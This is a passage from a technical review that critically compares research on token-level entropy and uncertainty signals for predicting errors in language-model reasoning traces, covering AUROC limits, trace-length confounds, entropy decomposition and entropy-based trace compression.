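The headline AUROC of 0.807 is for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K. On ProntoQA, the classifier is close to chance for both Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. The comparison with self-certainty also gives the classifier an advantage, because it learns from labelled solutions to the same benchmark, while self-certainty is a single untrained score. Even so, self-certainty matches the classifier for Qwen 3 on GSM8K.

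Guessing may explain some of the weak results on ProntoQA. The puzzles ask whether a statement is true or false, so a model can get half of them right without any reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, derives a limit on AUROC for such tests. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of true-or-false questions right because it knows 20 percent of the answers and guesses the other 80 percent. A third of its right answers are then known and two thirds are lucky. A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but no signal in the output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The highest possible AUROC is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or 0.67. In general, for accuracy a and a chance rate of c:

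K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

highest AUROC = K/a + ½ (1 − K) c/a, where K is the share of answers the model knows.

An AUROC of 0.67 might therefore be a poor result for an accurate model and nearly perfect for one that mostly guesses.

In all five models, wrong traces had higher uncertainty on most measures in the early, middle and late parts. One exception was epistemic uncertainty about the final answer, which was lower for wrong answers. The evidence about how uncertainty changes over a trace is less clear. According to the results section and the abstract, uncertainty falls more steeply in correct traces, but the discussion section associates a steeper fall with wrong ones. In Llama 3.1, uncertainty follows a straight line more closely in correct traces, while in the reasoning models it does so in wrong ones.

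One example also shows why individual peaks in uncertainty are hard to interpret. Qwen 3 answered two versions of a question that asks how much more likely one result of rolling a die is than another. It got one wrong because it chose the ratio of the two probabilities instead of the difference. Uncertainty at that choice was about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But uncertainty also peaked in the correct trace, where the model chose the difference, so the peaks seem to mark a decision, whether right or wrong. The largest peaks in both traces came at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, which Grünefeld and colleagues attribute to tokenization.

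### Committed and persistent failures

Thoria and colleagues study when signs of failure appear in a trace, and distinguish two kinds of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and uncertainty in the first part of the trace predicts failure better than uncertainty across the whole trace. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach, and each additional stretch of text improves the prediction.

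Their test works as follows:

1. A model writes one solution to each question at a temperature of 0.6.
2. For the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and for the full trace, a program computes the five scores introduced earlier, such as entropy and margin, at each position. It takes the mean and the maximum of each, which gives ten features.
3. A logistic regression predicts failure from the ten features, again on solutions that it was not trained on. PR-AUC measures how well it does with each window.
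4. If PR-AUC peaks at an early window and then falls, the configuration counts as committed, and the peak is its "commitment point". Otherwise it counts as persistent.

Each configuration pairs a model with a benchmark. The researchers used eight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). They split one pairing by difficulty into four configurations. Of the 23 configurations, 14 were committed and 9 were persistent.

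The differences behind these labels are often small:

| Configuration | Label | Best early window | PR-AUC, early | PR-AUC, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, LiveCodeBench | committed | 256 tokens | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | committed | 256 tokens | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o, GPQA Diamond | committed | 1,024 tokens | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GPQA Diamond | persistent | 400 tokens | 0.30 | 0.27 |
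| GPT-OSS 20B, GSM8K | persistent | 2,048 tokens | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | persistent | 2,048 tokens | 0.816 | 0.821 |

Gemma on LiveCodeBench clearly shows the committed pattern, and the confidence interval for its difference excludes zero. GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond is also labeled committed, based on a difference of 0.005. Qwen3.5-9B has a larger difference in the same direction on that benchmark but is labeled persistent, probably because its interval is very wide (−0.09 to +0.16). The two kinds of failure may be real, but these data don't separate them clearly.

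In the pooled results for the 14 committed configurations, the best early window beats the full trace by 0.013 PR-AUC, with an interval of 0.005 to 0.020. This small advantage is hard to interpret because Thoria and colleagues used the same difference to label configurations as committed. They report the early window's 14 wins out of 14 as strong statistical evidence, but a configuration where it lost could not have been in the group. Choosing the best of up to six windows on the same data also inflates the difference. If every window were exactly as informative as the full trace, random variation would usually put at least one ahead.

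The persistent configurations are a somewhat fairer test. The researchers predicted that no early window would beat the full trace, and by their own count this held in six of nine cases. The other three were very close to zero. Adding the 14 committed cases gives their overall figure of 20 correct predictions out of 23.

The commitment point also describes a configuration as a whole. It is the window length at which a classifier best separates many failed solutions from many successful ones, so it doesn't locate the mistake in any particular trace. The name suggests that something happens in the model at that position, but showing this would require other evidence, such as step labels. The early mistakes in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* are consistent with the idea, though they come from a different and much smaller model.

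Early tokens were also informative in an experiment with no right answers. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, had GPT-4o-mini argue for and against the merits of school essays. GPT-5-mini then graded each argument on instruction-following, justification and use of evidence. For most of these grades, the best predictor was the range of log-probabilities over the first three tokens. The rank correlations were weak to moderate, from 0.09 to 0.39, and probably somewhat too high because the paper reports only the best of many features for each grade. Three tokens contain almost no argument, so this feature may reflect the opening wording of a response more than the quality of its reasoning. The grades are also another model's opinion, which is a looser target than any of the three in this report.

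### Configurations left out

The 23 configurations don't include every one that Thoria and colleagues ran. They excluded a configuration if its failure rate was outside the range of 15 to 60 percent and its AUROC was below 0.55. Two configurations met both conditions:

| Configuration | Failure rate | AUROC | PR-AUC, full trace | PR-AUC from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH-500 | 14.6% | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
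| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA Diamond | 63.4% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

In both, the classifier did worse than guessing. A trained classifier with no useful information can easily score slightly below 0.5 on new data, so there was probably no usable signal, even a reversed one. The failure rates were only just outside the permitted range.

It is reasonable to leave out configurations with extreme failure rates. Qwen3.5-9B failed only 1.1 percent of GSM8K questions, too few failures to train or test on. But a rule that also filters by AUROC removes configurations partly because the signal failed in them. The remaining results describe how token-level uncertainty behaves where it works reasonably well, but they can't show how often it works.

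The researchers also left out analytical reasoning. They ran four models on AR-LSAT, a set of questions from the American law school admission test, and all four fell outside the permitted range. They openly report this as a decision about scope, but it is a warning for anyone who wants to apply the method to legal or analytical reasoning.

### Compared with sampling agreement

Thoria and colleagues compared their features with sampling agreement for predicting failure on GPQA Diamond, using 15 solutions per question from each of three models. Uncertainty from a single solution had a PR-AUC of about 0.42, and agreement had about 0.78. For Gemma 4 31B, which failed 43 of the 198 questions, guessing would give 0.22. Uncertainty in a single solution therefore helps predict failure, but much less than agreement across 15 solutions does.

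Compared with agreement alone, combining the two raised PR-AUC by 0.026 for Gemma 4 31B, 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.045 for Qwen3.5-122B. The intervals for all three increases include zero. An increase for every model is mildly encouraging, but this would happen one time in eight if the combination were equally likely to help or hurt.

A larger test suggests such improvements may not carry over to new benchmarks. Althoubi generated eight solutions per problem from eight models on five benchmarks, and trained a combination of six signals on MATH-500. The signals included agreement, trace length, and the entropy and log-probability of the answer tokens. Over all five benchmarks, the combination's average AUROC was 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone. On the four benchmarks it was not trained on, the average difference was −0.0003, and the combination did worse than agreement alone for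 five of the eight models.

### Shape or magnitude

Researchers also disagree about whether the amount of uncertainty in a trace matters more than how it changes. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, argues that the change matters more. Thoria and colleagues cite this work but report that the amount is more useful. The two papers measure different entropies, so both could be right.

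Zhao measures uncertainty from sampled final answers rather than from the distribution over next tokens. A model writes a solution, and a program divides it into steps. The program samples five short completions from the end of each step and extracts their final answers. The entropy Hₖ of those five answers measures how uncertain the final answer still is after step k. A solution is "monotone" if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

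Suppose five completions after the first step give three different answers, split two, two and one. The entropy is 1.05 nats. A split of three and two gives 0.67, four and one gives 0.50, and five matching answers give zero. Two solutions might then have these curves:

- 1.05, 0.67, 0.50, 0
- 1.05, 0.50, 0.67, 0

Both fall by 1.05 nats in total, but only the top one falls monotonically. With five samples, one changed answer can break the pattern, so some violations are bound to be noise.

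On 300 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 68.8 percent of the time when entropy fell monotonically over the solution and 46.8 percent when it did not. Accuracy was 50.8 percent with one violation of this pattern and 28.6 percent with two or more, but the size of a violation made no difference. The total fall in entropy had no significant relation to correctness (rank correlation −0.06) and was on average slightly larger for wrong solutions. A likely reason is that a model can settle quickly on a wrong answer.

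Mistral-7B showed a larger gap on GSM8K, 72.3 percent against 37.6 percent, and the figures on MATH-500 were 63.7 and 30.4 percent. But the size of the effect is uncertain. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave gaps of only 5 to 14 points. The run on all of GSM8K found 93.2 percent against 81.7 percent, which implies an overall accuracy of about 90 percent. Overall accuracy in the sample of 300 was 63 percent. That difference is too large to be chance, so something else about the two runs must have differed.

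There is less evidence for magnitude. Thoria and colleagues use ten features, all means and maxima, which measure how high uncertainty is but not how it moves within a window. They state that magnitude features are more predictive than shape alone, but don't include a table comparing them. Grünefeld and colleagues use both kinds of feature for next-token uncertainty. In their classifiers, average levels had most of the weight when only the start of a trace was available, and slope and linearity gained weight as the trace grew. Weights are only a rough guide to importance when features overlap this much, but the result suggests that both kinds contribute.

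Next-token entropy can be high when the answer is settled and only the wording is open. It can also be low throughout a routine calculation while the answer still depends on a choice several steps later. Answer entropy, estimated by sampling the answer after each step, measures only whether the answer is settled.

Althoubi found that entropy over eight sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for each of the eight models. Entropy at the tokens of the written final answer was erratic. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, its AUROC was 0.39 on MATH-500 and 0.80 on AIME, so ranking solutions by it would do worse than chance on MATH-500 but quite well on AIME.

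The steady fall in answer entropy should therefore be compared with other sampling methods. Zhao estimates that measuring it uses about 1,500 tokens per question. Keeping only the 73.7 percent of solutions that were monotone gave 68.8 percent accuracy. Writing three complete solutions per question and keeping the same share of questions, ranked by agreement, gave 70.6 percent accuracy with about 830 tokens.

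### Trace length

Wrong traces tend to be longer. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one on all four benchmarks, although the two groups overlapped substantially. Length can confound any study of uncertainty, because sums and maxima tend to rise with length, and a solution with more steps has more chances to break a monotone pattern. A score can then predict failure mostly because it tracks length, as the summed scores in the TokUR experiments did.

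*U-Space* lengthened traces without adding information that should change the model's certainty. The uncertainty scores still changed, some in opposite directions. The paper attributes this to differences in how the scores combine tokens.

Length is also a good predictor in its own right. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested it on ten datasets, most of them knowledge questions. The AUROC values for OpenThinker2-32B, a reasoning model, were on average:

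| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trace length, shorter is better | 0.728 |
| Count of the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy | 0.738 |
| Probability of the whole sequence | 0.744 |

All three are nearly the same, and neither of the other two is independent of length. The median rank correlation between trace length and the count of high-entropy tokens was well above 0.8. Devic and colleagues take this to explain why length works, on the reading that a model with more points of high uncertainty writes more. The correlation fits the opposite reading equally well, that longer traces have more room for such tokens.

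Devic and colleagues also examined whether training causes the effect. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, divides the training signal for each response by its length. A wrong response therefore gets a weaker penalty per token if it is long, which could teach a model to be wordy when it is wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that removes this division. The average AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after the variant. The division doesn't seem to be the cause, although the effect was small in both cases.

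In Devic and colleagues' experiments, length became useful only after reasoning training. Althoubi disputes that this training is necessary. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 for all eight models, and the highest value was for Gemma-3-27B, which had no reasoning training. Switching reasoning on or off in the two models that allowed it also made little difference. Althoubi suggests that question format explains the disagreement. Length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, where solutions vary widely in length, but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to what Devic and colleagues used.

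In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), by contrast, most models did slightly better when they wrote longer traces. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter. The correlations were weak, below 0.2 even for the two models where they were statistically significant. Wrong traces thus seem to be longer mainly in mathematics and question answering.

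These figures make a length-only baseline important, but several of the main experiments lack one. Grünefeld and colleagues don't report how well length alone predicts correctness on GSM8K or ProntoQA. Their best AUROC is lower than the AUROCs for length on MATH-500. Those come from different models and problems, but they show how strong the missing baseline could be. Grünefeld and colleagues also discarded traces that never reached an answer, about 10 percent for the two reasoning models. These traces are probably among the longest failures.

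Zhao does include the baseline. Over all possible cut-offs, ranking solutions by their number of steps did as well as ranking them by monotonicity. After correction for length, the correlation between monotonicity and correctness fell only slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18. So monotonicity contains some information that length does not, but as a practical filter it has little advantage over counting steps.

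Thoria and colleagues deal with length by deleting everything after the final answer before they compute the features. This made a large difference in one test, which asked whether a model's uncertainty could identify the questions that need repeated sampling. They set aside the 30 percent of questions on which each model was most confident, then checked how many of the majority vote's errors were among the rest:

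| Model | Errors of the majority vote | Caught with the full output | Caught with the text after the answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 71% | 92% |

Text after the answer therefore hid part of the signal here. The numbers are small, but anyone who computes such scores should probably remove that text. Removing it still doesn't correct for the length of the reasoning before the answer, which makes up most of a long trace.

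Short prefixes are a better control for length. If every trace has at least 256 tokens, features from the first 256 can't directly reflect total length. Thoria and colleagues found that predictions from such prefixes were often about as good as those from full traces. Grünefeld and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.80 on GSM8K with the first 300 tokens, though some GSM8K solutions may be shorter than that, in which case length still has some influence. These results are the best evidence that token-level uncertainty is more than a proxy for length.

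Using a prefix doesn't remove the effect of difficulty. Hard problems tend to produce long, uncertain and wrong solutions, so a score may separate hard problems from easy ones rather than wrong solutions from right ones. Devic and colleagues checked this for length with 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Among questions with similar ratings, length still predicted correctness better than chance. However, another model's rating is an imperfect measure of how hard a question is for the model that answers it.

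Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem would control for difficulty. The main results of Grünefeld and colleagues, Thoria and colleagues and Zhao don't allow this comparison, because each has only one solution per problem. Difficulty is less likely to explain the entropy spike in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, because the paper compares neighbouring segments of the same trace, and a difficult problem would raise the entropy of both.

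## Does token entropy measure doubt about the reasoning or choice of wording?

Where entropy is high, the likely next tokens may take the reasoning in different directions, or they may be different ways of writing the same thing. The formula uses only the tokens' probabilities, so both cases can give the same value. Entropy can therefore be higher in wrong solutions even if much of it comes from the choice of wording.

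### Harmless variation

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, give an example from a puzzle about football players who swap positions. At one point Claire should have become right midfielder, but a Llama model wrote "left" (probability 0.773) instead of "right" (0.222), and its final answer repeated the mistake. The model later opened its conclusion with "At the end of the match", where "At" had a probability of only 0.252 and the main alternatives were "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173). When the researchers regenerated the text from each of these three words, the conclusion was the same.

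Token probability thus makes the harmless word "At" look far more suspect than the actual mistake, "left". Entropy does too, since the probabilities imply at least 1.35 nats at "At" and only about 0.6 at "left".

Semantic entropy avoids this problem for final answers by grouping those with the same meaning. This is harder inside a trace, because the effect of a token often depends on what the model writes next. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which can split the probability at a position even though the choice is unimportant. It proposes inserting each candidate token and generating continuations from it. This directly tests whether the choice matters, but takes far more computation than measuring entropy.

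The share of high-entropy tokens that are harmless variation depends on what counts as a real decision. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares "planning tokens", which set the strategy of a solution, with the 30 percent of tokens that have the highest entropy. Most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The rest aren't all harmless, because a choice between two digits can decide the answer even though it isn't a plan.

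*A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) tests whether the choice of token at high-entropy positions changes the meaning of the text. It uses diffusion language models, which don't have to fill in text from left to right. The researchers took the 1 percent of positions with the highest entropy, inserted each of the five most likely tokens, and let the model complete the text. On GSM8K, 44 percent of these positions led to two or more completions with different meanings, and on the harder MATH problems 79 percent did. At the remaining positions, all five tokens led to the same meaning.

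Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, ran a similar test on ordinary language models. Entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision, so they looked for positions where it had just risen. For each MATH-500 problem, they chose five positions with large rises and five with small rises or none, then regenerated the rest of the solution 16 times from each. They conclude that large rises in entropy are useful for locating the consequential decisions in a solution.

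### Sensitivity to small changes

Wen and colleagues propose a way to separate doubt from harmless variation that takes less computation. They slightly change the embeddings of the earlier tokens (the vectors that represent them at the model's input) and measure how much the probability of each written token changes. In the football puzzle, one such change lowered the probability of "At" only from 0.252 to 0.248, but it lowered "left" from 0.773 to 0.696 and raised "right" from 0.222 to 0.295. The natural log of the probability fell by 0.105 for "left" and by 0.016 for "At".

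There are two versions of the score. The random version adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every embedding, repeats this 20 times, and takes the variance of the token's log-probability:

score(t) = Var[ log p(xₜ | H + ε) ], where H is the set of embeddings and ε is the noise.

For small noise, the change in log-probability is approximately normally distributed, with a variance v equal to this score. The chance that the log-probability falls by at least c is Φ(−c/√v), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The chance of a fall of at least 0.1 is about 16 percent when the score is 0.01 and less than 0.1 percent when it is 0.001.

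The adversarial version replaces the noise with a single change in the worst direction. It computes how the log-probability of the whole response, F, depends on each embedding, then moves every coordinate by α = 0.0001 in the direction that lowers F:

Ĥ = H − α · sign(∇F(H))

score(t) = log p(xₜ | H) − log p(xₜ | Ĥ)

Both versions score all the tokens of a finished solution together. Llama-3.1-8B took 12.8 seconds on average to generate a response. The random version added 0.9 seconds and the adversarial version added 0.3. Both need access to the embeddings, and the adversarial version also needs gradients, so neither works through a commercial interface that returns only text and log-probabilities.

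For each model, Wen and colleagues tested the scores on responses with at least one wrong step, 300 from MATH and 300 from a set of logic puzzles. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each response, and people who checked 180 of these labels agreed with 94 percent of them. The researchers treated each sentence as a step, scored it by its most suspect token, and flagged the top 10 percent of steps. The table shows how often the first wrong step was among the flagged steps.

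| Score | Llama 3.1 8B: maths | Llama: logic | Qwen 2.5 7B: maths | Qwen: logic | Mistral 7B: maths | Mistral: logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| TokUR | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Random perturbation | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Flagging steps at random would find roughly 10 percent of the errors, so entropy is only a little better than chance for Mistral and about twice as good as chance for the other two models. The adversarial score does considerably better, although it still misses more than half of the errors. Its lead over entropy was smaller on GPQA with newer models, at 0.32 against entropy's 0.18 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.36 against 0.28 for Qwen3.5-27B, with 100 responses each.

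This is evidence about step validity, but every response in the test contained an error, and the task was only to find where. Wen and colleagues note that scores from different responses may not be comparable, so a high score somewhere in a solution doesn't show that the solution is wrong.

In a further test, the researchers used solutions whose steps were all correct, but for questions on which repeated answers often disagreed. They regenerated each flagged step ten times and counted the errors. For Llama on mathematics, the riskiest step in the top 10 percent had an average error rate of 0.31 with the adversarial score and 0.23 with entropy. A correct step can therefore be partly a matter of luck, and the adversarial score is somewhat better than entropy at finding such steps.

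Part of the improvement may come from ignoring function words. A word like "At" depends little on earlier steps, so small changes to those steps hardly affect it, while "left" depends on them heavily. Wen and colleagues suggest that sensitive tokens are more likely to carry information from earlier reasoning. TokenSAR, an older score that gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning, found between 19 and 30 percent of the first errors. It beat entropy in five of the six columns and tied in the other, but it was well below the adversarial score, so filtering out unimportant words probably isn't the whole explanation.

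The method also did poorly on factual errors. In celebrity biographies, the two perturbation scores separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68, while a method based on repeated generation reached 0.78 to 0.89.

### "Forking" tokens

Many high-entropy tokens are connectives. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote in response to AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.672. Among tokens that occurred about 100 times or more, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mainly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they regard them as points where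 the reasoning can take different paths.

To test this, they changed the sampling temperature separately for tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats (the forking tokens) and for those below it. Lowering the temperature only for the forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only for the others. Raising it only for the other tokens could produce nonsense, and gave much worse results than raising it only for the forking tokens.

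Much of this contrast would probably appear even if most forks were harmless. Halving the temperature changes almost nothing when one token already has a probability of 0.99, because it only raises that probability to 0.9999. Raising the temperature where only one token is acceptable introduces errors. Reducing variety at the forks made the answers worse, which is more informative because it suggests that some of the choices there matter.

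Other work finds that connectives have unusually high entropy. Park and Lei (2026), in *Where Reasoning Breaks*, found that logical connectives had high entropy more often than any other category of token, at every threshold they used. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that the top 5 percent of tokens by entropy in a trace were mostly markers of doubt or transition, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and few were technical terms.

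*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) reports different results. It chooses forks by a measure of model confidence, and the ten most common were variables, digits and operators such as "=" and "+". On one set of problems, 83 percent of forks came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. The difference may come partly from the measure and partly from the way of counting, because a very common symbol can top a list of forks even if its average entropy is low. *ReSET* (2026) adds that entropy depends heavily on the surrounding step. Symbols usually have low entropy, but they can exceed the threshold in an uncertain step.

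When a model writes a stock phrase, it is uncertain mainly about how to start it. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, measured entropy in 115 million tokens of reasoning traces, including frequent phrases such as "Let me reconsider". The second token of a two-token phrase had 33 percent less entropy than tokens outside such phrases. In phrases of 16 or more tokens, the tokens after the first had 79 percent less. This explains how connectives can have high entropy although they belong to formulaic phrases. The model can begin its next thought in several ways, but after it begins a stock phrase, the remaining tokens are easier to predict.

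A few uncertain tokens can also dominate an average. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, sorted 45.9 million tokens from three distilled reasoning models by entropy. The 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. They describe the tokens that contributed most as mainly transition words, so they treat mean entropy as a "soft count" of such words. If this is right, a classifier that uses mean entropy may partly be measuring how often words like "wait" and "but" appear. However, the chart behind their description includes only complete English words, so digits and symbols could not have appeared in it.

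### Splitting entropy into three parts

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, show how to calculate exactly how much of the entropy comes from connectives. They list connectives and formatting tokens, which they call the scaffold, and treat every other token as content. At each position, let s be the total probability of the scaffold tokens. Sampling a token is then equivalent to choosing between scaffold and content, with probabilities s and 1 − s, and then picking one token from the chosen group.

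A scaffold token v has probability s · p^S(v), where p^S(v) is its probability within the scaffold group. Its negative log-probability is therefore −log s − log p^S(v). Weighting this by the token's probability and adding up over the group gives −s log s + s·H^S, where H^S is the entropy within the scaffold group. The content tokens similarly contribute −(1 − s) log(1 − s) + (1 − s)·H^C. The sum is the entropy of the whole distribution:

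H = H_b(s) + s·H^S + (1 − s)·H^C

where H_b(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s).

The three terms measure uncertainty about whether a connective comes next, which connective it would be, and what the content would be. The formula holds for any way of dividing the vocabulary into two groups.

Suppose position A comes between two thoughts, where the model is equally likely to write a connective or content. If it writes a connective, eight are equally likely, and if it writes content, the choice is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.08. Position B is in the middle of a calculation, where a connective is unlikely but the choice of content has an entropy of 1.34, close to that of an even choice among four options.

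| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a connective or formatting token, s | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Connective entropy, H^S | 2.08 | 1.00 |
| Content entropy, H^C | 0.08 | 1.34 |
| H_b(s) | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| s·H^S | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| (1 − s)·H^C | 0.04 | 1.31 |
| Total entropy, H | 1.77 nats | 1.43 nats |

A has higher total entropy than the other position, although its content entropy is about 17 times smaller. A program that uses total entropy to find doubtful steps would flag A first.

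Papamichalis and Ruane measured how often connectives and formatting drive high token entropy, using GSM8K and MATH-500 problems and a list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens. They examined the 20 percent of positions with the highest total entropy. In models trained on mathematical text or distilled from a reasoning model, connectives and formatting drove the entropy at 26 to 41 percent of these positions. The share was 19 to 24 percent for other Qwen2.5 models and 0 to 3 percent for the older GPT-2 and Pythia models.

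The lower figures are for models that read reference solutions. When an ordinary Qwen2.5 model wrote its own solutions to GSM8K problems, the share was 35 percent, the same as for a distilled reasoning model on those problems. The kinds of model may therefore differ less in practice than the three ranges suggest.

Connectives and formatting still account for the smaller part of the entropy. In the distilled model's own solutions, about 60 percent of the mean entropy came from content and about 20 percent from each of the other two terms. But the choice of measure changes which positions look uncertain. Only 57 to 59 percent of the positions in the top fifth by total entropy were also in the top fifth by content entropy.

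Content entropy can also reflect choice of wording as well as doubt about the reasoning, because content here means every token that is not on the list, so choices between synonyms still count. The result also depends on which words are listed. The scaffold's share was larger when Papamichalis and Ruane added common function words to the list.

### Do connectives choose the route?

One objection to removing connectives from the entropy is that they are part of the reasoning. A model that writes "so" will probably continue its argument, and one that writes "but" may look for a problem with it. If the choice of connective does affect the argument in this way, removing connectives would also remove some of the uncertainty about the reasoning.

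Papamichalis and Ruane accept this objection in principle and tried to measure the effect. They swapped connectives at the same point in a trace and compared the probabilities of the next content token. In a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, the choice of connective carried 0.81 nats of information about that token, with a 95 percent interval of 0.76 to 0.85. For comparison, two equally likely connectives that always led to two different tokens would carry 0.69 nats.

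Connectives clearly influence what the model writes next, but this does not mean they influence the answer, because grammar alone would have some effect on the wording. The word after "because" often differs from the word after "therefore", even in two versions of the same argument. Papamichalis and Ruane prove that the choice of connective can add to the variety of final answers only through its influence on later content. Their 0.81 nats shows that this influence exists, but not how much of it reaches the answer.

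High next-token entropy at a connective may also not mean that the model is drawing broadly on the earlier text. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) compares next-token entropy with attention entropy, which measures how widely the model's attention is spread over earlier tokens. Words such as "Wait" and "Since" often had high next-token entropy while attention was concentrated on a few tokens. Many symbols and formulas had high entropy on both measures. These groups are descriptive, and the comparison doesn't establish which kind of uncertainty leads to errors.

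Papamichalis and Ruane measured only models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Their decomposition shows that entropy mixes several choices, but they did not test whether content entropy detects errors better than total entropy does. It is therefore unknown whether separating the choices would improve the AUROCs in the previous section.

### Deleting tokens by entropy

If entropy identified the important parts of a trace, a program could delete the rest without changing the answer. Several methods for shortening traces rely on this idea, but some delete low-entropy text as predictable filler, while others delete high-entropy text as noise.

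Papamichalis and Ruane tested both total and content-based scores. They had a model write a solution, then removed the box containing its final answer. A program kept a fixed share of the tokens, and the model had to answer from those. They scored tokens by surprisal, the negative log-probability of the written token, but entropy gave nearly the same results. Content surprisal excludes connectives and computes each remaining token's probability within the content group.

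Choosing which half of the tokens to keep by content surprisal instead of ordinary surprisal raised accuracy on GSM8K from 20 to 52 percent. But keeping just the last half of the solution gave 75 percent, as high as keeping all of it. An audit found that models often state the answer in a sentence before they put it in the box, so the end of a solution usually still contained the answer. Even the last quarter contained the correct answer in 79 percent of cases, and the model could copy it.

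They repeated the test after deleting the final sentence and every restatement of the correct answer. The table gives the accuracy of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

| What the program keeps | Half, original | Half, answers removed | Three quarters, original | Three quarters, answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest surprisal | 20% | 8% | 46% | 11% |
| Highest content surprisal | 52% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
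| Random tokens | 39% | 12% | 59% | 22% |
| Random continuous block | 62% | 41% | 70% | 42% |
| End of the solution | 75% | 39% | 75% | 40% |
| Whole solution | 76% | 41% | 76% | 41% |

Much of the original accuracy therefore came from copying, though perhaps less than the drop suggests, because the deleted sentences may also have contained real reasoning. When half the tokens were kept, the large advantage of content surprisal almost disappeared, and it did no better than random tokens. When three quarters were kept, it still did much better than ordinary surprisal. But in every test with the answers removed, a random continuous block did at least as well as tokens selected by any individual-token score, so keeping the text readable seems to matter more than keeping its most surprising words.

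Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with six larger or newer models, including gpt-oss-120b, in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*. They shortened reasoning traces by keeping whole sentences with the highest or lowest mean entropy, and compared this with keeping sentences at random. Averaged over all degrees of compression, neither method was meaningfully better than random selection on AIME problems or logic puzzles. When at least half of the trace was deleted, gpt-oss-20b retained 78 to 90 percent of its original performance on AIME with random selection, 60 to 89 percent with high-entropy sentences, and 40 to 79 percent with low-entropy sentences.

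The result was different for individual tokens. Keeping low-entropy tokens usually beat random selection on mathematics but not on other tasks. Candussio and colleagues suspected that digits were responsible, since they usually have low entropy and carry much of a calculation's content. To test this, they kept selected tokens and restored the internal activations each had in the full trace. Keeping only number tokens then recovered nearly all of the original performance on AIME with 10 to 20 percent of the trace. On MATH-500, keeping low-entropy tokens other than numbers did worse than random selection.

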